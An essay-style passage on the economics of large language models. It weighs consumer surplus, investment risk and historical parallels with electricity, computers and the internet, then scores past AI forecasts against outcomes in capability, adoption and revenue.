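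If the productivity J-curve applies to AI, the lack of visible gains so far is a weak objection to the spending, but the curve does not show how much spending is right. Building may also make sense for each company but not for all of them together. If customers move to whichever laboratory has the best model and enough capacity, a company that builds too little loses them. But if five companies each build enough to serve half the market, some of them will have built too much.

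### What users get beyond what they pay

Revenue also leaves out *consumer surplus*, the value users get from a product above what they pay for it. Suppose a chatbot is worth $30 a month to a student, $10 to a shopkeeper and $2 to a pensioner. If it is free, the company earns nothing and the three users gain $42. If it costs $20, only the student buys it, so the company earns $20 and the student gains $10. Revenue has risen, but the total benefit has fallen from $42 to $30. Revenue can therefore be a very poor measure of the value of a product such as ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing.

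The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this surplus in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered American adults a choice between keeping access to generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. On average, users wanted $98 to give up a month of access. Multiplying that by about 82 million users and twelve months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024, many times what Americans paid for the products that year.

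A serious weakness of the method is that people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. In a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, which very few people would or could pay. People should also ask for little to give up ChatGPT alone, because they can switch to Gemini, but they would have no close substitute if they lost every chatbot. A few very large answers can also raise the average. And someone who uses a chatbot at work may be counting time savings that already appear in productivity estimates, so adding the two figures would count some benefits twice.

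People may also misjudge the benefit, as METR's programmers did. A pupil who uses a chatbot to finish homework might want a lot of money to give it up, even if they learn less because of it. The $97 billion is better treated as evidence that the surplus is large than as a measurement of it. Even a quarter of it would be about $24 billion a year, and the estimate comes from a period when the models were much weaker and fewer people used them.

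### A useful technology and a bad investment

Investors can lose money on something that benefits everyone else, because users keep part of the value. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years. It needs revenue of $44 billion a year to earn a 10 per cent return, but gets only $30 billion, of which it keeps $18 billion after running costs. Five such payments, discounted at 10 per cent, are worth $68 billion today, so the investors lose $32 billion. If the service is worth twice what customers pay, customers gain $30 billion a year, worth $114 billion today. The country as a whole is then $82 billion better off, even after the investors' loss.

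Overbuilding can also waste resources. If half as many chips would have served the same customers, the other $50 billion would have been wasted, and the electricians and engineers could have built something else. The service would be equally useful either way. According to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence Bank of England says*, an article on the Bank's July 2026 report, the Bank thought AI could raise productivity in a range of industries but doubted the scale and timing of those gains and the companies' ability to make money from them.

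A fall in share prices would therefore not settle whether language models are useful. Companies in the Nasdaq index, which includes most of the large technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November and then recovered part of it, although the models worked as well at the end of the week as at the start. Share prices also depend on interest rates and on how much competition reduces profits. Anthropic's price reductions cost its shareholders $600 million and saved its customers the same amount, at least on the work they would have bought anyway. A price war could ruin the shareholders of several laboratories while making the models cheaper, and so more useful, for everyone else.

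Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

A crash could still affect users, because laboratories with less money would probably offer fewer free services and train fewer new models. In judging whether the models are useful, the cause of a crash would matter more than its size. A fall in prices because lenders became nervous or rivals cut their charges would not cast doubt on the models' usefulness. It would be strong evidence against their value if prices fell because firms that had used agents for a year were cancelling them and returning to their old methods. Those cancellations would appear in the laboratories' retention figures.

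## Comparison with the internet, computers and electricity

Anthropic's large customers are still increasing their spending on language models, but most firms have little to show for using them. Defenders of the technology often reply that important inventions start this way. Their argument has five steps:

1. Sceptics doubted computers and the internet in their early years, and manufacturers took decades to make full use of electric power.
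2. For years, each of the three added little to measured productivity.
3. Each then proved important.
4. Language models also have their sceptics, and have added little to measured productivity so far.
5. Language models will therefore probably prove important too.

A single late success is enough to show that small effects after four years can grow later. The fifth step goes further by assuming that technologies with slow starts usually succeed, and that the technologies are alike in some way that matters. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a paper about such comparisons, criticizes them for conveying a sense of historical scale without isolating the property that makes them hold. Economists have identified that property for electricity, which paid off only after manufacturers rebuilt their factories around it.

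### Electric motors in factories

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day however few machines were working, and if the engine broke down, production could stop throughout the building. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electric motors replaced this system in stages:

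1. *One motor for the old shafts.* From about 1883, manufacturers swapped the engine for a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. *A motor for each group of machines.* By the late 1890s, some factories were using short shafts, each with its own motor.
3. *A motor for each machine.* The overhead shafts and belts disappeared.

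The last stage brought the largest gains. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so firms could arrange them in the order of the work. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories and alter one department without stopping the others.

The Stanford economist Paul David made this history famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts David's figures. Around 1900, two decades after the first practical light bulbs, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power. David's main explanation was that the old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Architects and engineers also had to work out new factory designs for each industry.

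The productivity gains from electricity came in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in that decade, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. By Devine's figures, output per hour rose by 72 per cent over the decade.

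Electric motors were only part of the reason American factories became more productive in the 1920s. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s factory workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s, yet their total factor productivity grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the First World War. David and Wright attribute much of the difference to American managers' experience with high wages and to the spread of high schools. A technology's capabilities are therefore a poor guide to how much a particular country will gain from it.

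Many firms that use language models seem to be at the first stage, like factories that installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts. Daly gives the example of lenders that use AI to review documents at the start of a loan application and to check the file at the end, but leave the process in between unchanged. Most American firms that use AI have changed nothing else to accommodate it. A closer parallel is the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, where AI raised output far more in newer code repositories than in older ones, much as electric power brought the largest gains in new buildings.

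David and Wright thought parallels with earlier technologies could justify telling people in the 1990s that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not show that productivity was bound to surge, or when.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this puzzle the *Solow paradox*. The line comes from a book review in *The New York Times*, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*.

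Firms kept buying computers anyway. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computers' share of American equipment investment, adjusted for prices, rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 per cent in 1996. It still describes productivity growth as flat, but the surge in productivity growth had probably begun by then, since revised figures later put its start before 1995.

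Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations for the paradox. One was that computers, though visible in every office, were a small part of the economy's equipment. David and Wright's figures support this for the time of Solow's remark. Office and computing equipment provided at most 1.5 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 18.4 per cent by 1992. Other economists blamed poor measurement, said the gains would take time, or concluded that computers were less productive than people thought.

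Productivity growth did eventually pick up, about 25 years after the first microprocessors, but the boom lasted only about a decade. Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* dates the slump in productivity growth from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, the resurgence from then to the mid-2000s, and the return to slow growth after that. Computers were not the only cause of the boom. Daly also mentions deregulation, global trade, and stable food and energy prices.

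The waiting times are a poor basis for predicting when AI will bring an economic boom, because they depend on when you start counting. David counted from the light bulb and the first power stations, and found a delay of about forty years. Daly counts from the discovery of the principles of electric power in the 1820s to 1840s, and gets nearly a century. She dates AI from the 1930s to 1950s, which would make a boom almost due. Counting forty years from ChatGPT's release would put it in the 2060s.

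Some economists think the current figures more closely resemble those of the 1990s. Bove (2026) reports in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* that, from about mid-1996, growth in output per hour sped up more than growth in total factor productivity, and the full gains took several more years to appear. The same gap has opened in recent years, but it is weak evidence of a coming boom because heavy spending on equipment alone can cause it.

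Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, distrusted the weak productivity figures and looked at individual firms instead. Daly recalls that wholesalers were using software to hold less stock and trucking companies were using satellite navigation to cut empty trips. Researchers at her bank also found managers asking how to redesign production around computers. The same test gives a mixed result for AI, as some software teams have reorganised around agents but few firms in other industries have.

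### The internet before and after the crash

The best-known dismissal of the internet appeared in *Newsweek* in February 1995. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for two decades, doubted that people would shop or read newspapers online. He had looked for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found hundreds of files but no quick answer, and he pointed out that there was no trustworthy way to send money. He described the internet of 1995 fairly, but he was wrong to treat these problems as permanent. Search engines and secure card payments later solved both.

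In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically, because most people have nothing to say to each other, and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. He misjudged people and was plainly wrong about the internet's growth. But productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, which shows that a technology can reshape shopping, news and friendship without permanently raising the growth rate.

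Investors overvalued internet companies, but use of the internet kept growing after share prices crashed. The Nasdaq share index peaked on 10 March 2000, had lost 78 per cent of its value by October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 per cent. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults were online in 2000 and about two thirds in 2005. Telecoms firms had also laid far more optical fibre than was needed at the time, and several went bankrupt, but later companies used the cables cheaply.

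This history suggests that a useful technology can be a poor investment, and that early leaders may not collect the profits. By 2004, when Google first sold shares to the public and Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook, many of the companies that investors had favoured in 1999 no longer existed.

### The technologies that stayed small

The argument from history is flawed because electricity, computers and the internet all succeeded, while many other technologies with the same early enthusiasm and slow start did not. The supersonic airliner Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 aircraft flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. Dean Kamen, who invented the Segway scooter, said in 2001 that it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy, but his company and its later owners sold only about 140,000 in nearly two decades.

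Nuclear power became a useful technology but fell far short of its forecasts. In the early 1970s the American government expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country had 104 that year, and they supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Language models could also prove useful but fall far short of forecasts.

The research firm Gartner draws a chart called the *hype cycle*, in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, and climb again to a plateau as people learn what it is good for. If technologies usually followed this path, disappointment with AI would be a sign that a recovery was coming.

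Most technologies don't follow Gartner's full hype cycle. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the investor Michael Mullany, reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in a single year and then vanished, and only a handful came close to following the whole curve. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These counts are rough, since Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgement and sometimes rename them, but they are enough to show that a trough predicts very little about what happens to a technology next.

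An invented example shows why a slow start is weak evidence that a technology will fail. Suppose that 40 of 100 heavily promoted technologies eventually become important. After four years, 36 of those 40 have had little effect on national statistics, and so have 57 of the other 60. If we know only that a technology has had little effect by then, its chance of becoming important is 36 in 93, or 39 per cent, compared with 40 per cent before we knew that.

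Other evidence, such as growth in customers' spending, is a much better guide to which slow starters will succeed. Suppose that by the fourth year, customers were quickly increasing their spending on 24 of the 36 slow starters that later succeeded, and on only 6 of the 57 that failed. A slow starter with such customers would have an 80 per cent chance of success (24 in 30). Language models have customers of this kind, at least in software, and the Segway never did. The case for their importance therefore rests mainly on what people do with them and pay for them. The historical comparison shows only that flat national statistics are a weak objection.

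### How fast people took them up

Language models have spread faster than the earlier technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and later updates, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, compare the share of working-age Americans who used each technology a given number of years after its first mass-market version. The starting points are IBM's personal computer in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022.

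| Years after launch | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | no data | 20% | 39% |
| Three | 20% | 30% | 55% |

The comparison favors generative AI, because the earlier technologies cost users much more to try. IBM's first personal computer cost at least $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money. A household that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and laptops that people already owned, partly thanks to those earlier technologies. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer when they counted only use for work, where employers usually buy the equipment.

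Narayanan and Kapoor add that the comparison measures how many people have adopted each technology, but not how much they use it. Someone who bought a computer in 1984 probably planned to use it often. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI might have spread more slowly than the personal computer if hours of use were counted.

About 17 years after electric motors first drove factory machines, they supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, Americans were using generative AI in 5 to 6 per cent of their working hours. By this measure, language models have spread several times faster than electric motors did. The comparison is rough, though, because counting hours worked with a chatbot open is a looser measure of use than counting the power that motors supplied.

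Large language models also spread quickly because people can start using them in a minute, but people can stop using them just as easily. A manufacturer that had rebuilt its factory around electric motors was unlikely to go back to steam. The number of users is therefore better evidence that people are curious about the models than that they are committed to them. Changes that are expensive to reverse, such as a redesigned loan department, would be stronger evidence of commitment.

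### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Even a technology that everyone adopts may raise productivity growth only briefly. Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution and three colleagues, two of them at the Federal Reserve Board, distinguish three kinds of invention, each with its own effect on growth:

- A *light bulb* brings a one-off gain, so productivity growth returns to its old rate once everyone has it.
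- A *dynamo* is a general-purpose technology, which can raise growth for decades.
- A *microscope* is an invention in the method of invention. It makes research cheaper or better, so its benefits arrive through all the later discoveries it makes possible.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) conclude that generative AI shows signs of being both a "dynamo", which spurs further innovation as it spreads, and a "microscope", which makes research more productive. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, but with great uncertainty about its size and timing. Their 2025 version reached a similar conclusion, although Lichtenberg's headline that year, *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold that AI will actually make workers more productive*, suggested that AI could be a "light bulb", whose boost to productivity growth fades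 once most people have adopted it.

The evidence for the dynamo is stronger. People are adopting the models, and other firms are using them to build copilots for office software, agents that handle medical paperwork, and tools that connect models to robots. The underlying technology is also getting cheaper. Baily and colleagues note that a $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007 and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, nearly sixty times as much computing per dollar. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024.

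However, meeting the definition of a general-purpose technology does not show how much a technology will add to the economy. Economists have applied the term to electricity, lasers and the waterwheel, and David and Wright were already worried in 1999 that "the concept may be getting out of hand."

The case for comparing AI to the microscope rests partly on how much it is used in research. Scientists account for a much larger share of requests to Claude than of employment, and since 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. Neither figure shows that research has become more productive. Baily and colleagues also leave open whether drafting papers and grant applications with AI saves time once the time spent checking the drafts is counted.

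They raise a deeper doubt about whether the models grasp the structure behind what they describe or rely on a "bag of heuristics", meaning rules of thumb. A system that relies on rules of thumb could hardly discover new laws of nature. The doubt has weakened because the mathematical and cryptographic results of 2026 are hard to explain that way. It still matters more in fields such as medicine, where a proof cannot replace an experiment.

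Baily and colleagues list other obstacles. Firms may not reorganise. Data centres are hard to put to another use if demand falls short, and past overbuilding of this kind has done substantial damage. They add that earlier digital technologies, including older kinds of machine learning, already contribute to today's growth rate, and that their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would then have to add as much as they did just to keep growth where it is. If it did, measured growth would not speed up, although it would have been slower without generative AI. In *Generative AI*, a shorter paper, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) expect the gains to last but to take a long time to arrive.

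### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor based a general forecast on this kind of history in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will be a tool that people control, like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. They separate four steps: researchers improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations change to make good use of them. The last two steps depend on how fast people and institutions can change. A hospital cannot rely on a new diagnostic system as soon as it does well on a test, because doctors must learn when it fails and regulators must approve it.

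Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this account. For example, AI tools have increased the amount of code programmers write far more than the amount of software they release.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people don't wait for institutions to adopt AI, since many professionals already consult chatbots regardless of their employers' rules. It also argued that slow adoption in hospitals or banks does not hold back the AI laboratories, which can use their own models to build better ones. Programming supports both points, since developers adopted the agents of late 2025 within months and the AI laboratories' own staff are among the heaviest users.

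The two sides disagree most about what happens if AI systems become able to do whole jobs. A tool has to fit into an existing organisation, as a motor had to fit into a factory. If a system could run a bookkeeping service from start to finish, old firms would not have to reorganise for it to spread, because a new firm could use it to undercut them. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that customers, courts and insurers would still need years to trust such a firm, and nobody has shown that a model can run one. Members of the two groups later published a joint article on their points of agreement, including that AI will be at least as important as the internet.

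### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences from the earlier technologies make language models less promising, and others make them more so.

Once a company has written a program or laid a cable, one more user costs it almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses chips and electricity. Baily and colleagues think this running cost, rather than the cost of training, limits the use of agents. Electricity is a closer comparison, since factories paid for every unit of power. Their switch to electric power gained momentum only after its inflation-adjusted price fell substantially around 1914 to 1917. AI could follow the same path if the price of a finished task keeps falling, but agents also use more computing per task as people give them harder work.

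An AI crash would leave much less for later users than the internet crash did, because chips don't last as long as fibre. The fibre laid in the late 1990s was still usable when demand caught up. Suppose a company spends $100 billion five years too early. If it bought fibre that lasts 25 years, the fibre is still worth $80 billion when demand arrives. If it spent $60 billion on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings and power supply that last 20, the chips are worthless by then and the rest is worth $30 billion.

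Language models are less reliable than electric motors, which do the same thing every time they are switched on. Users have to check a model's output, and this could keep the gains below those of earlier technologies even after firms reorganise to use the models.

Users of language models often get a better model within months without buying new equipment, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install one. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown faster than any comparable measure of motors or personal computers did. Rapid improvement shortens the wait for a useful product, but it also gives firms a reason to delay, because a manager who redesigns a department around this year's model may have to do it again next year.

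Unlike electric motors, language models can do some of the work of fitting themselves into a business. For example, an agent can write the program that connects a firm's accounts to its order system, or draft a training manual for staff. This might make adoption faster than it was for electricity, which took decades in large part because each industry had to work out the details. Models can help much less with matters that require agreement between people, such as who is responsible for a mistake or which department loses its budget.

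## Predictions checked against outcomes

Many predictions about language models came with dates that have now passed, so we can check whether people expected too much. The models have mostly turned out more capable than forecast, and their makers have mostly earned more. The effects on jobs and company output have been smaller than the heads of AI companies predicted.

### How to score a forecast

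The usual score for a probability is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3 per cent. Their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of bias, since an event with a true chance of 2.3 per cent still happens about once in 43 tries. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence.

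Forecasters can also give a range. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, they gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. Nine in ten of the ranges should turn out right. On a question about programming contests, Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. He saw the same overconfidence in people who expected mass unemployment and in people who thought the models would never be useful. Some respondents were 90 per cent sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI's valuation was close to $1.4 trillion in late 2026, so that range already looks far too low.

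### Capability

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. The heads of AI companies were slightly over-optimistic, and his rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Todd made his own forecasts in August 2025 for a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

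The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with those from a survey of 421 people around the start of 2025, which Epoch AI reviewed with two other groups.

| Forecaster | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (expert = 1) | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| Survey median | SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
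| Survey median | Cybench, computer security | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Survey median | OSWorld, using ordinary programs | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Survey median | FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd | FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
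| Most forecasters | METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |

The survey's respondents were close on most of these tests and too high on one. They were enthusiasts, mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026. So the claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for test scores in 2025, when the people with the highest expectations were about right.

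Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a score goes from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, adding two points a year gives 6 and then 8 per cent, while doubling gives 8 and then 16.

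The most aggressive well-known forecast predicted progress only moderately faster than what occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a best score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so that ten months of predicted progress would take about fifteen. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

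Forecasters' largest errors were in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an early report from the panel Todd joined, the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such advances in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

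Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The title now looks wrong, but the essay's complaint that the systems are unreliable still has some force. He did better with a narrow forecast that had a deadline. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of the ten hard tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, marks this as correct and counts perhaps one of the tasks, reading comprehension, as achieved.

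Other sceptics described the models accurately but expected their weaknesses to last. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suspected that they were the wrong tool for the job. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks he was probably right at the time but that the models are now close to the best human forecasters. Their success with open problems in mathematics changed his mind about their limits.

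### Breadth

There are fewer forecasts of how much people would use the models for work. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. He forecast 12 per cent by 2027 and thinks this could still be on track. But 5.7 per cent matches the share of working hours spent using AI that Bick, Blandin and Deming measured in mid-2025, and their figure was 5.3 per cent by August 2026. If Todd is using the same series, the share would have to more than double by the end of 2027 to meet his forecast.

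Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. This was far too high for American code as a whole. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction was still untrue seven months later, even when read charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone. By the second quarter of 2026, however, the company's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Amodei seems to have been early about the laboratories, as Todd's rule would suggest, but he was much further off about everyone else.

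### Value

In January 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss. Evidence from firms mostly supports that grade. Around the end of 2025, about nine in ten executives in four countries reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over three years. Altman's defenders could point to the software companies where code output rose sharply. They could also point to the word "may" in his sentence, which makes the prediction compatible with any outcome and so impossible to score properly.

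Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The deadline is 2030, and unemployment has stayed near 4.1 per cent since late 2024. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. He was referring to systems that analyse images, which have since cut the reading work in breast screening. Hospitals still need radiologists, whose job includes more than reading scans, and overlooking the rest of a job is a common mistake in such predictions.

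Most forecasters did not share these expectations. Todd and most of his fellow panellists correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Cautious forecasters underestimated the models' capability and revenue, but it was company heads who overestimated how quickly the models would affect jobs and productivity in other people's businesses.

The enthusiasts in Epoch AI's review underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Some of them had expected job losses to alarm the public.

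### Timing

The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the question, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in the year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion.

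Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reported a later cut in OpenAI's figure, but this does not undermine Todd's comparison, because the $70 billion figure it corrected dates from September. Todd's total is consistent with the lower figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which are $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

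The remaining problem is that Anthropic's revenue includes the share its cloud partners keep. According to 龙's report on the company's prospectus, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 47 per cent of its 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. The table deducts those fees from the third-quarter results, first assuming that 47 per cent of sales went through partners, as in 2025, and then assuming that all of them did.

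| Third quarter of 2026 | As reported | 47% of sales through partners | All sales through partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | $15.7bn | $14.3bn |
| OpenAI | $10.0bn | $10.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Both, multiplied by four | $108bn | $103bn | $97bn |

Even the lowest total is above $90 billion, so the superforecasters were too cautious. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion of revenue for the leading laboratories by the end of 2026 was probably too high, because the two largest had reached about $130 billion by the autumn. Growth is also slowing. The third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before (Collins 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

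Sceptics' predictions of a crash have so far been early. In August 2024 Marcus wrote in *Why the Collapse of the Generative AI Bubble May Be Imminent* that a collapse was likely before the end of that year. Revenue instead grew about twentyfold over the next two years. If the fall in technology shares in November 2026 proves to be the crash he expected, his prediction will have been two years early. That timing error matters as much to an investor as Amodei's error does to a programmer deciding whether to change career.

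### Which predictions people can score

Most of these comparisons use test scores and revenue, because both can be measured on a given date. Hardly anyone forecast in 2024 how much faster accountants would close their clients' books in 2026, and there would be no agreed figure to check such a forecast against. Companies also train their models with well-known tests in mind, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. The evidence from these comparisons is therefore strongest on what the models can do and weakest on how broadly useful and how valuable they are, which sceptics dispute most.

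The misses are also related. One better model raises the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks together, so three forecasts that were too low may reflect one unexpected improvement. The results also depend on when the forecasts were scored, and Todd scored everyone after a year of unusually rapid progress. In the summer of 2025, *AI 2027* looked much too fast, and its authors moved their forecasts later during that year. Two of the three then moved them earlier again in the first months of 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

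The choice of predictions can also determine the result. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions and found one correct, the Olympiad medal. Because the site picks the most prominent claims, which tend to be extreme, its 20 per cent success rate is a good reason to be wary of famous people's statements but a poor guide to forecasts in general.

### Why the ten-year forecasts have to wait

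Acemoglu's ceiling of 0.66 per cent over a decade is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its estimate of the latest year's productivity growth by 0.3 points between two releases, more than four times as much. Nobody could see an effect that small in the national figures, and even in the 2030s economists will have to estimate how fast productivity would have grown without AI. They can check his inputs sooner, such as the share of tasks that AI affects. Amodei's warning will be easier to judge, because an unemployment rate of 10 per cent would be obvious.

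### What people expect next

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups for forecasts: economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median answer in every group, including the staff of AI companies, was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in official and private forecasts. All five groups also expected large advances in AI by 2030.

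The researchers then described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and asked what would follow. Economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the growth rate would be about the same as America's after the Second World War.

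Expectations of when such systems will arrive are further apart. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Amodei's warning about unemployment implies a much earlier date. The panel's record on test scores suggests that its dates may be too late, and the company heads' dates may be too early given their record on jobs.

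Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups. The experts' disagreement about 2050 was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Another year of record test scores would therefore do little to settle the argument among economists, who would learn more from firms that have used agents for several years.
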